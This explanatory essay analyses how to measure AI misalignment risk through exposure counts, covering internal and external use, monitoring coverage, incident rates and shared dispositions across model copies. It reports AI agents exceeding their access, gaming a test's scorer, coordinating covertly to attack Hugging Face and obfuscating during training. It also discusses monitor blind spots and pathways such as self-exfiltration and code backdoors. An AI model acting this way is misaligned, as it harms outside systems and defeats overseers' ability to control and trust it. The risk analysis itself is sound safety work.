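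The blogger also suggests that Anthropic may be keeping Model 2 in-house because it is too specialised to sell, it is too dangerous, or Anthropic doesn't want to speed up its competitors. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them.

For counting, the number of unreleased models matters more than Model 2 does. The example developer uses 24 models in a year and releases 8 of them. Suppose the other 16 are side branches, from which no later model descends. With a redraw probability of 0.1, the 8 releases make 2.6 draws on average and the side branches add another 1.6. The risk for the year is 0.42%, but counting only releases gives 0.26%. If the released models instead descend from the unreleased ones, any change in disposition can pass to the next release, so a release count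 that allows for the extra training in between would miss less of the risk.

That calculation assumes that every harmful disposition leads to harm once the model is in use. An exploratory version that runs a few tests and then sits in storage has little opportunity to cause harm. Model 1 may be closer to that case. Model 2 works all day on the company's code and data, and there is no good reason to give it less weight than a released model.

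### An hour inside and an hour outside

Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of the total sabotage risk to come from its own use of its models. Inside the company, models tend to get powerful tools and permissions earliest and have large amounts of computing power within reach. Anthropic also thinks that goals such as self-preservation are most likely to become prominent there, and that sabotage there could do most to change the later course of AI. For example, a deliberately bad line of code in the software that trains or monitors models could affect every later model, not just one customer's app.

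Anthropic does, however, monitor its own use much more closely than its customers' use. In February, an automatic monitor checked at least 10% of the prompts from most internal users of Claude Code. For outside customers, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond voluntary reports from users and researchers. By August, one internal monitor checked the model's reasoning and output in all traffic from the most common agent tools, for most internal users, and another sampled 25% of the potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. Anthropic's researchers reviewed about 50 flagged sessions a week by hand.

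thezvi points out some gaps. The monitors skip steps in which the model doesn't use a tool, so a model could plan or try to persuade someone there without being seen. A second-stage filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also threw out most of the real problems.

Better monitoring can cancel out greater access, but it has to be very good. Suppose an agent inside the example developer has ten times as many chances per hour to cause serious harm as an agent working for a customer, and nobody monitors the customer's agent for sabotage. If internal monitoring stops 80% of attempts, an hour of internal use is still twice as dangerous as an hour of customer use. At 90% the two are equally dangerous, and at 95% the internal hour is half as dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end, so it's hard to say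 whether they stopped more or less than 90% of attempts.

### Eight pathways, six of them internal

Anthropic organises its analysis around eight pathways to harm, each an intermediate outcome that would make a later catastrophe more likely. In the table, sandbagging means doing a task badly on purpose, and the last column gives Anthropic's February judgement of what Opus 4.6 would have had to do.

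| Pathway | What the model would do | Where it needs access | Misaligned actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do safety research slightly badly, over and over | Inside its developer | Many, simple |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Plant a few costly bugs or tamper with a few key experiments | Inside its developer | Few, hard |
| Code backdoors | Hide weaknesses in the company's code for later models to use | Inside its developer | Few, hard |
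| Poisoned training data | Give a successor misaligned goals through the data it learns from | Inside its developer | A moderate number, moderately hard |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy model weights to an outside server and keep running there | Inside its developer | Few, hard |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep an unmonitored copy running on the company's systems | Inside its developer | A moderate number, hard |
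| Sabotage at other AI developers | Do similar things at another company that uses the model | Inside another developer | Varied |
| Decision sabotage in governments | Skew the information that reaches decision-makers | Inside a major government | Many, moderately hard |

An unreleased model can take the first six pathways, but the last two require someone else to have the model. Only a small set of customers could use Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model left those two out. The update still concluded that the overall risk was higher than for earlier models. The risk was higher despite the narrower release because Anthropic's staff were using a more capable model with more autonomy.

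An hour can be a sensible unit for internal use in the sixth pathway, the launch of a rogue copy. Anthropic thinks that even one successful launch could have serious consequences, so each hour in which a model could attempt it adds some risk. Diffuse sandbagging, however, is harmful only if the model underperforms across a great many tasks, because a single badly written experiment does almost no harm. The chance that the model is disposed to sandbag therefore matters more than any one hour.

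The six-to-two split doesn't measure how the risk divides, because the pathways aren't equally likely. The list may also be incomplete. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post on the August report, describes Anthropic's case for the list as roughly that the company tried its best to think of pathways and came up with these. thezvi finds many of the eight a little cartoonish compared with what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, where most of the harm was incidental to something else the agents were doing. Such harm doesn't require a model that aims to undermine safety research, and it can start anywhere a model has tools.

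### How safe is outside use?

In August, Anthropic also argued that outside use adds less risk because it is probably smaller in volume and more conservative than the company's own.

Whether the claim about volume holds depends on which models it covers. The misalignment analysis covers Mythos 5 and Model 2. Nobody outside Anthropic uses Model 2, and only vetted partners use Mythos 5 under that name, so the claim is nearly true by definition for these two. But the volume of outside use could be much larger if it includes the public's use of Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's weights. thezvi mentions that adoption of Fable 5 has been relatively low, which helps Anthropic's case. The report also covers only the period up to 15 July, by which time Fable 5 had been available for a few weeks at most. Anthropic expected the general public, major governments and large technology companies to make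 substantial use of older models such as Opus 4.6.

Some use is neither internal nor public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month arrangement with contractors, averaging about 12 million exchanges a month. The missing filters guard against misuse, so this is not a misalignment incident, but it shows that an outside group using models on special terms can generate a lot of traffic that counts of employees' agents or public releases might not include.

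The claim that outsiders are more conservative is more important and harder to check. It has some support, since governments adopt new technology slowly and Anthropic's terms forbid other companies from using its tools to develop competing frontier models. However, Anthropic says that privacy limits how well it can enforce those terms, and that it knows less about outside use than about its own. Some outsiders also deliberately give models a lot of freedom. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet with its cyber safeguards off, though this was an unusual case because it was a safety test.

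Suppose the example developer's internal agents account for a state risk of 0.1% a year. If customers run ten times as many agent-hours at a hundredth of the internal hazard per hour, they add 0.01%. At a tenth of the internal hazard, they add 0.1%, doubling the state risk. So Anthropic could be wrong about volume without much effect on its conclusion, but a tenfold error about how conservatively customers use its models would matter a lot.

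### Incidents of 2026, by stage

The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 give some idea of where models misbehave before, or without, a public release. The table lists a selection from Anthropic and OpenAI, none of them catastrophic.

| Stage | What happened | Counts that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | During the training of Mythos Preview, the model sometimes expanded its own access when something blocked it | Training runs; agent-hours, if they include training |
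| Training | On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round a limit on internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run | Training runs; agent-hours, if they include training |
| Evaluation | In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems | Internal checkpoints; releases, for the released models only; agent-hours, if they include tests |
| Evaluation | Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a UK government test | Releases; agent-hours, if they include outside testers |
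| Evaluation | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Agent-hours, if they include tests |
| Internal use | Anthropic let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring | Internal checkpoints; model-months; agent-hours |

The first entry comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its training runs. The last is a lapse in safeguards, which thezvi lists among the disclosures in the August report, and I would count it as an exposure whether or not the agents did anything wrong. The September training incident comes from a Press Trust of India report, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

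Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three evaluation incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's testing environment, which gave the models unintended internet access. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their capabilities. One of the three models was unreleased, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so a count of releases would have omitted it. A count of model-months in service would have missed all three incidents, since a model under test isn't in service.

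A stage is also a label that the developer applies, and the model may be mistaken about which stage it is in. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar quotes the company's account of an incident in which Mythos 5 recognised that what it was about to do would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An evaluation is a smaller exposure than real use only if the model cannot act outside the test environment.

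According to the letter, the earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. For about three months, Anthropic's tally of such incidents would have been zero. An outsider who took that zero as evidence of a low hazard per evaluation would have been wrong, because incidents had gone undetected.

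After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1, citing increased uncertainty. According to thezvi, the August report also reclassifies February's risk as low. The February models had not changed, but evidence from evaluations, including one of an unreleased model, raised the estimate for February. It would be odd to use such evidence to set the hazard without counting evaluations as exposures.

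### Is a training run an exposure?

Training affects the total risk in two ways. First, it produces the model's disposition, and step hazard and the redraw probability describe the danger from that. Second, the model can do damage during training. In reinforcement learning, developers now often have a model repeatedly use tools in a simulated workplace and reward the results they like. If the simulation connects to anything real, the model can cause harm before it is finished.

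The September incident at OpenAI is the clearest case of the second kind in the table. OpenAI responded by pausing other training, evaluation and inference (ordinary running) with tools for its most capable models. In effect, it treated all of these as one type of exposure, in which a capable model could act.

Before training, Anthropic checks the environments for tasks that a model could cheat on or that might reward seeking power. During training, it monitors reinforcement learning episodes. For Mythos Preview, it found and fixed many problems before training, but some got through. While monitoring, Anthropic found no clear deception for purposes other than, roughly, solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. But it did see earlier versions of the model actively obfuscate in rare cases. Customers never used those versions, so a count that starts at release would exclude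 the worst behaviour Anthropic observed.

Anthropic now reviews models between training and full internal use. For Model 2, the review included a limited internal deployment in places with better controls. This review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and relies mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints. thezvi objects that internal deployment may be the most dangerous moment, in which case the main review should come before it. This seems right for a model like Model 2, which will never have a public release to trigger the longer review.

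Evidence from older checkpoints is useful only to the extent that the redraw probability between them and the deployed model is low. A limited deployment makes sense whatever that probability is, because it produces evidence about the deployed model itself while its opportunities to cause harm are still small.

The example developer's hazard per generation already covers training, so training needs no separate line there. If the developer works from agent-hours, it has to add the hours that models spend acting in training. Suppose there are 100 million of these a year, on top of the 262.8 million hours of ordinary internal work, which carry a state risk of 0.1%. At the same hourly hazard, the training hours would add 0.038 percentage points with no protection. They would add about 0.004 points if sandboxes, the sealed environments that keep a model away from real systems, removed 90% of the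 hazard. The incidents above suggest that a developer shouldn't assume a sandbox is airtight, and thezvi writes that Anthropic mostly doesn't.

### What outsiders can count

Anyone can count public releases, but for Anthropic's internal models the August report gives outsiders only a lower bound. It describes two models and does not give the number of exploratory versions behind them. The length of internal use is also uncertain. Maheshwari and colleagues could establish only that Mythos Preview was used internally for "at least" six weeks.

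The reports also lag behind the models. The August report, published on the 14th, covers only the period up to 15 July, before the release of Opus 5. Parts of the February and April reports are redacted. Anthropic shows the redacted text to an internal stress-testing team, and planned to show the redacted text from April to some external reviewers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report but did not.

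Outsiders can't count checkpoints, training hours or the hours each internal model works. They also can't calculate an incident rate, because they learn of an incident only if the company notices and discloses it, and they seldom know how many hours passed without one. Even the two internal models that Anthropic has described are hard to follow over time. If a future Claude descends from Model 2, Model 2's months of internal service are evidence about the new model's disposition, but someone who knows the new model only by its product name can't make that connection.

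## Can exposure be measured in runs or hours of use?

Unlike outsiders, a developer can use its own logs to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. It can measure use in queries, runs or agent-hours. A query is one message to a model, which gets one reply. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction until the agent stops or its time runs out, and it may contain thousands of actions. Agent-hours measure how long the runs take.

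### What a clean test can show

Suppose a developer runs a test 1,000 times and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p per run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, or about e^(−1000p). That chance is about 5% when p is 3 in 1,000, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such 1,000-run tests would have at least one failure. In general, the 95% upper bound on the rate after n runs without a failure is about 3/n.

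After 1,000 runs with no events, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 events per million runs. This follows from the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper bound at 3/n after n clean runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use and that somebody notices every event. If reviewers catch only half of the events, the bound doubles to 6/n.

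Clean runs alone can't establish the tiny rates that matter for a catastrophe. The example developer's yearly risk of 0.2% came to 7.6 in a trillion per agent-hour. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the developer would need about 395 billion clean agent-hours, which would take its fleet of 30,000 agents about 1,500 years. (These and later figures for the example developer are illustrative.) The developer therefore has to learn from milder, more frequent events, or learn more from each test than whether the model passed.

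### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A model chooses its words partly at random, so one query can receive many different replies. Jones and colleagues use this to learn more from each test query. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses when tested once may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Recording this probability for every test query shows how close the model came to failing, even if it never failed in testing.

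Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few worst queries. To forecast how bad these will be, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If 1/n is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

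log(1/n) = aψ + b

This is a straight line, so it can be extended from a short stretch. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, read the score for a much larger n from the line, and convert that score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6 and the top query has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the trend is a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, which is more than a hundred times the highest probability in the test. The same fit gives the aggregate risk over all queries and the share of queries above any chosen threshold.

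To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large.

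Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to misalignment. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, then gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. On questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would need a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points. Choosing a misaligned answer on a questionnaire is also very different from taking the action it describes, as they acknowledge.

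The forecasts account only for a change in the number of queries, not for changes in the queries themselves, which happen when a company gives its agents new tools or sells to a new kind of customer. The deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests.

### Estimating the risk of one query

Sampling thousands of replies to every query takes a lot of computation, so for most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues used a proxy that takes less, such as the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate the chance of any harmful reply.

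The researchers first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse. A few hundred samples from this version contain many harmful replies. They then weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe one would. If half of the unsafe model's replies are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimated rate of harmful replies for the original is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

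In their tests, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500. By the 3/n rule, 500 clean samples from the original model would only have shown that the rate was below 0.6%, a bound sixty times higher than 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also showed that testing a model with one reply per request can miss most of the requests it will sometimes answer harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, with no tricks to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it replied once with its most likely words, but 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B on single replies but reached only 63.9% after repeated sampling, so the ranking of models can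 depend on the number of samples.

The probability of harm also often changed by several powers of ten when another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping roughly the same meaning and adding no tricks. With the model Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a harm probability of about 1 in a million, but one paraphrase of it had a probability of 19%. A hazard "per query" is therefore an average over queries whose probabilities of harm can differ by a factor of 100,000 or more.

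The method needs access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which replies are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering. They measured two misaligned traits, flattery and making things up, with 20 leading questions for each. An agent that works for a day with tools is much harder to assess, and the published evidence on agents consists mostly of simple counts.

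### Ten runs in 122 and six in 141,006

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) gives one such count. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents, built on seven models, had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

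The rate of unsanctioned actions differed a great deal between models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, took both of its unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs. The other nine runs with unsanctioned actions were therefore all by Mythos 5, and they made up 21% of its 43 runs. The remaining five models had no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them. By the 3/n rule, their shared rate could still be as high as 6.8%, so these runs don't show that they were any safer than Sol.

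Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. Fortune (2026) describes each run as an individual test session in a controlled environment. One incident spanned four runs against the same company, so the three incidents involved six runs.

Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access", which may include many runs in which no connection was open. thezvi reads the figure more loosely, as the number of times a model had an open connection to the internet. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office listed the time period, the models and the types of evaluation behind the number among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered.

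Anthropic (2026) later published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It found the incident in transcripts that the automated search in its first review had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, non-hacking evaluations and the logs of subagents (helper copies that an agent starts for part of a task). A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents, now covering seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

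| Count | What counted as an event | Events | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 10 of 122 runs | 82,000 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | Same | 9 of 43 runs | 209,000 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | Same | 1 of 35 runs | 29,000 |
| AISI, the other five models | Same | 0 of 44 runs | Below 68,000 |
| Anthropic, July review | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | 6 of 141,006 runs | 43 |
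| Anthropic, wider scan | Same, or anything as severe | 7 of about 481 million transcripts | 0.015 |

AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times the rate from Anthropic's July review. Anthropic's rate then fell almost 3,000-fold, even though its number of incidents went up, because it added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which a break-in was much less likely or impossible.

Most of the gap between AISI and Anthropic probably comes from the settings. Both had switched off the misuse filters, but AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within its limits. Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet access, and most may have had none. If only 1% of the 141,006 runs had a working connection, the rate among those would be 0.43% instead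 of 0.0043%. AISI also set a lower bar for an event, counting attempts to deceive somebody online even if they failed. Because it had only 122 runs, its experts could review them all by hand as well as by machine.

The same model can take harmful actions at very different rates depending on how it is used. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out an attack.

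A rate is almost useless for estimating a total unless the setting it was measured in is known. If each of the example developer's agent-hours were a separate run, AISI's rate would give 21.5 million runs with unsanctioned actions in a year. The rate from Anthropic's July review would give about 11,000, and the rate from its wider scan would give about 4. To use any of these figures, a developer has to know how much of its own traffic resembles a hacking test with an open connection.

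The 481 million transcripts are also the closest thing to a published count of agent traffic inside Anthropic, but they make a poor denominator. Anthropic describes the scan as an intentionally wide net, so it isn't a complete record of what its agents did. The scan also includes subagent logs, so one run may appear as many transcripts.

### When runs get longer

The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic hasn't said how long the other runs were, so nobody outside the company can turn its count into a rate per hour. Measurements in runs and in hours would also diverge over time if the average length of a run changed.

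If the length of the average task doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so the same number of runs contains eight times as many hours. Suppose the example developer's 262.8 million agent-hours consist of one-hour runs and carry a state risk of 0.1%. A year later, it does the same number of runs at eight hours each, which takes 240,000 agents instead of 30,000. The state risk is still 0.1% if the hazard per run is fixed, but it rises to 0.8% if the hazard per hour is fixed.

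If instead the developer keeps its 30,000 agents, it completes only an eighth as many runs. Someone who counts runs would then report that risk fell from 0.1% to 0.0125%, although the agents are as busy as before.

A hazard per run makes sense if the danger comes mainly from how a run begins, such as a bad prompt or a connection left open by mistake, while a hazard per hour makes sense if each action carries its own small chance of harm. Mythos 5's run of 1,881 actions has elements of both. The model reached the real internet at action 30 and had decided to publish a malicious software package by action 69, but it didn't succeed until about action 1,400. An evaluator who had stopped the run after 1,000 actions would have recorded much suspicious behaviour but no malicious package.

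The hazard may also rise as a run goes on. Anthropic replayed parts of this run and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues doing something because it has already been doing it. If that is common, the thirtieth hour of a run is more dangerous than the first, and even a count of hours would understate the effect of longer tasks.

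Short tests can't rule this out. After 1,000 one-hour runs without an incident, the upper bound on the risk is 0.3% an hour. Over a 34-hour run, the risk could therefore be as high as 9.7%, or higher if the later hours are riskier than the first.

An hour of use isn't a fixed amount of activity either. Mythos 5's run lasted 10 to 34 hours, which works out to between 55 and 188 actions an hour, and a faster model would take more in the same time. Hours of use by one model also aren't independent, because every copy has the same disposition.

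### Counting misaligned computations

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides use more finely than any of these. According to thezvi, it defines misalignment as a hidden property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would have to consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the document that sets out how Claude should behave). It counts even if nobody can observe it. Scheming counts even if it takes place within one forward pass, the calculation that produces a single word or piece of a word, and even if the resulting text looks harmless.

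The report then defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. It splits the risk within its eight pathways into three kinds: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations, and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of the harm that safeguards don't prevent. For example, a 1% chance of occurring, a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes and safeguards that stop 90% of the harm would give 0.01%. (These numbers are an illustration. Anthropic rates the factors in words, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".)

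The definition has some real advantages. It covers training, testing, internal work and public use with one unit, and it doesn't change when runs get longer. Expected harms also add up in a way that probabilities don't. If 100 computations each have a 1% chance of doing one unit of damage, the expected damage is one unit, whether they fail independently or all together. The chance of at least some damage is 63% if they are independent and 1% if they all fail together. (For a catastrophe that can happen only once, dependence matters again, because a later failure adds no harm if an earlier one has already caused it.)

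thezvi's objection is that the definition is an accounting identity. Total harm equals the sum of the harms from each computation by definition, and any misalignment must be either known or unknown. He agrees that all this is true, but doesn't know how to add up the harms or what to do with the result. This seems right as far as measurement goes. There is no list of computations to add up, and whether a given one is misaligned depends on what a person with full understanding would think, which may take interpretability tools that don't yet exist.

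Anthropic's incidents show how hard it is to classify even behaviour that people can read in full. In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a longer look at the same runs, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and called both misalignment. It had found, for example, that separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the evidence from the run to be signs of a real system when they saw it piece by piece. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only three places, or about 1% of its actions. A count of misaligned computations based on the same transcripts would have gone from close to none to a great many.

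The definition also leaves out honest mistakes. thezvi passes on a point by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that an AI could cause harm by starting subagents carelessly, without any misaligned computation of its own at the start.

The identity at least shows where Anthropic's argument is weakest. thezvi accepts that severe misalignment would probably be noticed if it appeared across many situations. But he rejects the claim that Anthropic would then be somewhat likely to prevent the harm, because if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would already have failed to detect it. The final rating doesn't come from the multiplication, since Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" only to allow for its own uncertainty.

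### Weeks in service as evidence

METR considered a much simpler kind of evidence in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible. It adds that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of what it could do.

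METR had reasons to want evidence from outside the laboratory. It thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and it knew of mildly misaligned behaviour that those tests had missed. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to estimate the limit of what the model could do by itself, and METR didn't trust the survey to catch worrying new abilities. METR also thought the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 were plausibly large enough that the earlier model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

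Four weeks without a major incident are very weak evidence if we count only the weeks, because they are compatible with a weekly hazard as high as 53%. The strength of the evidence depends on the amount and variety of use in those weeks. If customers did 100 million runs, an invented figure, the upper bound on the hazard would be 3 in 100 million per run, provided that somebody would have noticed a major incident.

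How much a clean record should lower the estimated risk depends on how visibly a bad model would behave. Suppose again that there is a 0.1% chance that a model has a harmful disposition. If that disposition would have a 50% chance of causing a public incident within a few weeks, a clean record over those weeks lowers the 0.1% to about 0.05%. If it would have only a 5% chance, the record lowers it to about 0.095%. Clean weeks are therefore decent evidence against reckless behaviour that outsiders would see and report, but poor evidence against slow sabotage of research, which happens mostly inside the developer and would not prompt customer complaints.

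A record can also look clean because nobody has found the incidents yet. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems during a test, after failing to abort its task. METR wrote its review in March, but Anthropic didn't find the transcripts until August. METR's statement about public use still stands, because the incident took place before release.

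## Do copies running at the same time count once or many times?

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same disposition. Training leaves either all 30,000 of the example developer's agents willing to sabotage research or none of them. Running more copies creates more opportunities for harm, but it doesn't make the model more likely to have a harmful disposition.

### One disposition, many copies

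Let q be the probability that a model has a dangerous disposition, and r the rate per agent-hour at which a copy with that disposition acts on it. If the disposition exists, the chance that at least one copy acts on it within T agent-hours is 1 − exp(−rT). The overall chance is therefore

P = q(1 − exp(−rT))

Suppose that q is 0.1% and r is one in a million. The average rate, over all the models the developer might have made, is q × r, or one harmful act per billion agent-hours. Someone who knows only that average might treat every hour as a separate gamble at those odds. The table compares the two approaches. (These and the later figures for the example developer are illustrations.)

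| Agent-hours | Risk if the disposition is shared | Risk if every hour is independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 0.063% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 262.8 million (one year) | 0.1% | 23% |

The average number of incidents is the same in both columns, about 0.26 a year. With a shared disposition, 999 out of 1,000 such models would cause no incidents that year and the other would cause about 263. With independent hours, 23% of the models would cause an incident, usually just one.

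The shared risk cannot exceed q, and a large fleet approaches that limit quickly. The 30,000 agents together work a million hours every 33 hours, so 63% of the year's risk falls in the first day and a half, and 95% in just over four days. This could justify leaving the number of copies out of Gan's equation. But state hazard in Gan's model keeps accumulating every month, whereas here a second month adds almost nothing unless something else changes, such as the work the agents do.

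### Why a short test can't tell the difference

In a test of 10,000 agent-hours, the shared and independent models both predict an incident about once in 100,000 tests. Their predictions differ only when rT is no longer small, which here means around a million hours. A year without an incident has a 99.9% chance under the shared model and a 77% chance under the independent one, so it would favour the shared model by a factor of only 1.3.

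A second incident would be much more informative than the first. After one incident, the shared model predicts another within about 33 hours, because every copy would have the disposition, while the independent model predicts a wait of almost four years. A developer will, and should, stop or change the model after a serious incident, but it can still replay the situation in a simulation. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model usually took a severely harmful action again, which points to a shared tendency in that situation rather than bad luck in one run.

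### When the independent count is right

Because models choose their words partly at random, an agent may pick a destructive command that other copies would almost never pick in the same position. If the danger comes from such slips, each hour adds a separate risk and 23% is the right figure for the year. Many slips are honest mistakes, which Anthropic leaves out of its misalignment analysis, but by rare chance a copy could also reason in a misaligned way.

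A real model presumably has both kinds of danger, and at scale even very rare slips can matter. In the example, a shared disposition contributes at most 0.1% a year. Independent slips would contribute as much at a rate of only 4 in a trillion per agent-hour, which is about 260 times lower than the average rate in the shared model and too low for any feasible test to rule out.

In a middle case, a disposition appears only in certain situations. Copies in the same situation then behave alike, but their behavior is little guide to what copies in other situations will do. The number of exposures is therefore the number of different situations. If the developer's agents do 20 kinds of work, and each kind has its own 0.1% chance of bringing out something harmful, the total chance is about 2%, however many copies do each kind.

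thezvi points out a problem with the context-dependent kind of misalignment in Anthropic's August report. The context could simply be that the model is confident it isn't in a test, or that it has a lot to gain. In that case none of the testing hours would belong in T, and a developer could test for a million hours without learning anything about q.

### How copies can be worse than the sum

In the cases so far, each extra copy adds either nothing or one more independent chance of harm. Copies can add more if they all meet the same trigger at once, if they pass behaviour to each other, or if a harm needs several of them acting together.

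Suppose a harm occurs only if at least 100 agents misbehave in the same hour, and each of the 30,000 misbehaves in one hour out of every 10,000. If they do so independently, about three misbehave in any given hour, and 100 practically never do. If the same trigger sets them all off, all 30,000 misbehave together in one hour out of 10,000, or about once every 14 months. The average rate per agent-hour is the same in both cases, but the harm practically never happens in the first and happens about every 14 months in the second.

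Copies can share a trigger without any contact between them. Anthropic writes that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents in its incidents, yet one incident spanned four runs against the same company, all in the same faulty environment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 had all of these features. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Some discovered they could leave notes for each other in a shared service that supplied software packages.

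According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that broke into parts of the company's production systems. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test's scorer worked so they could fool it.

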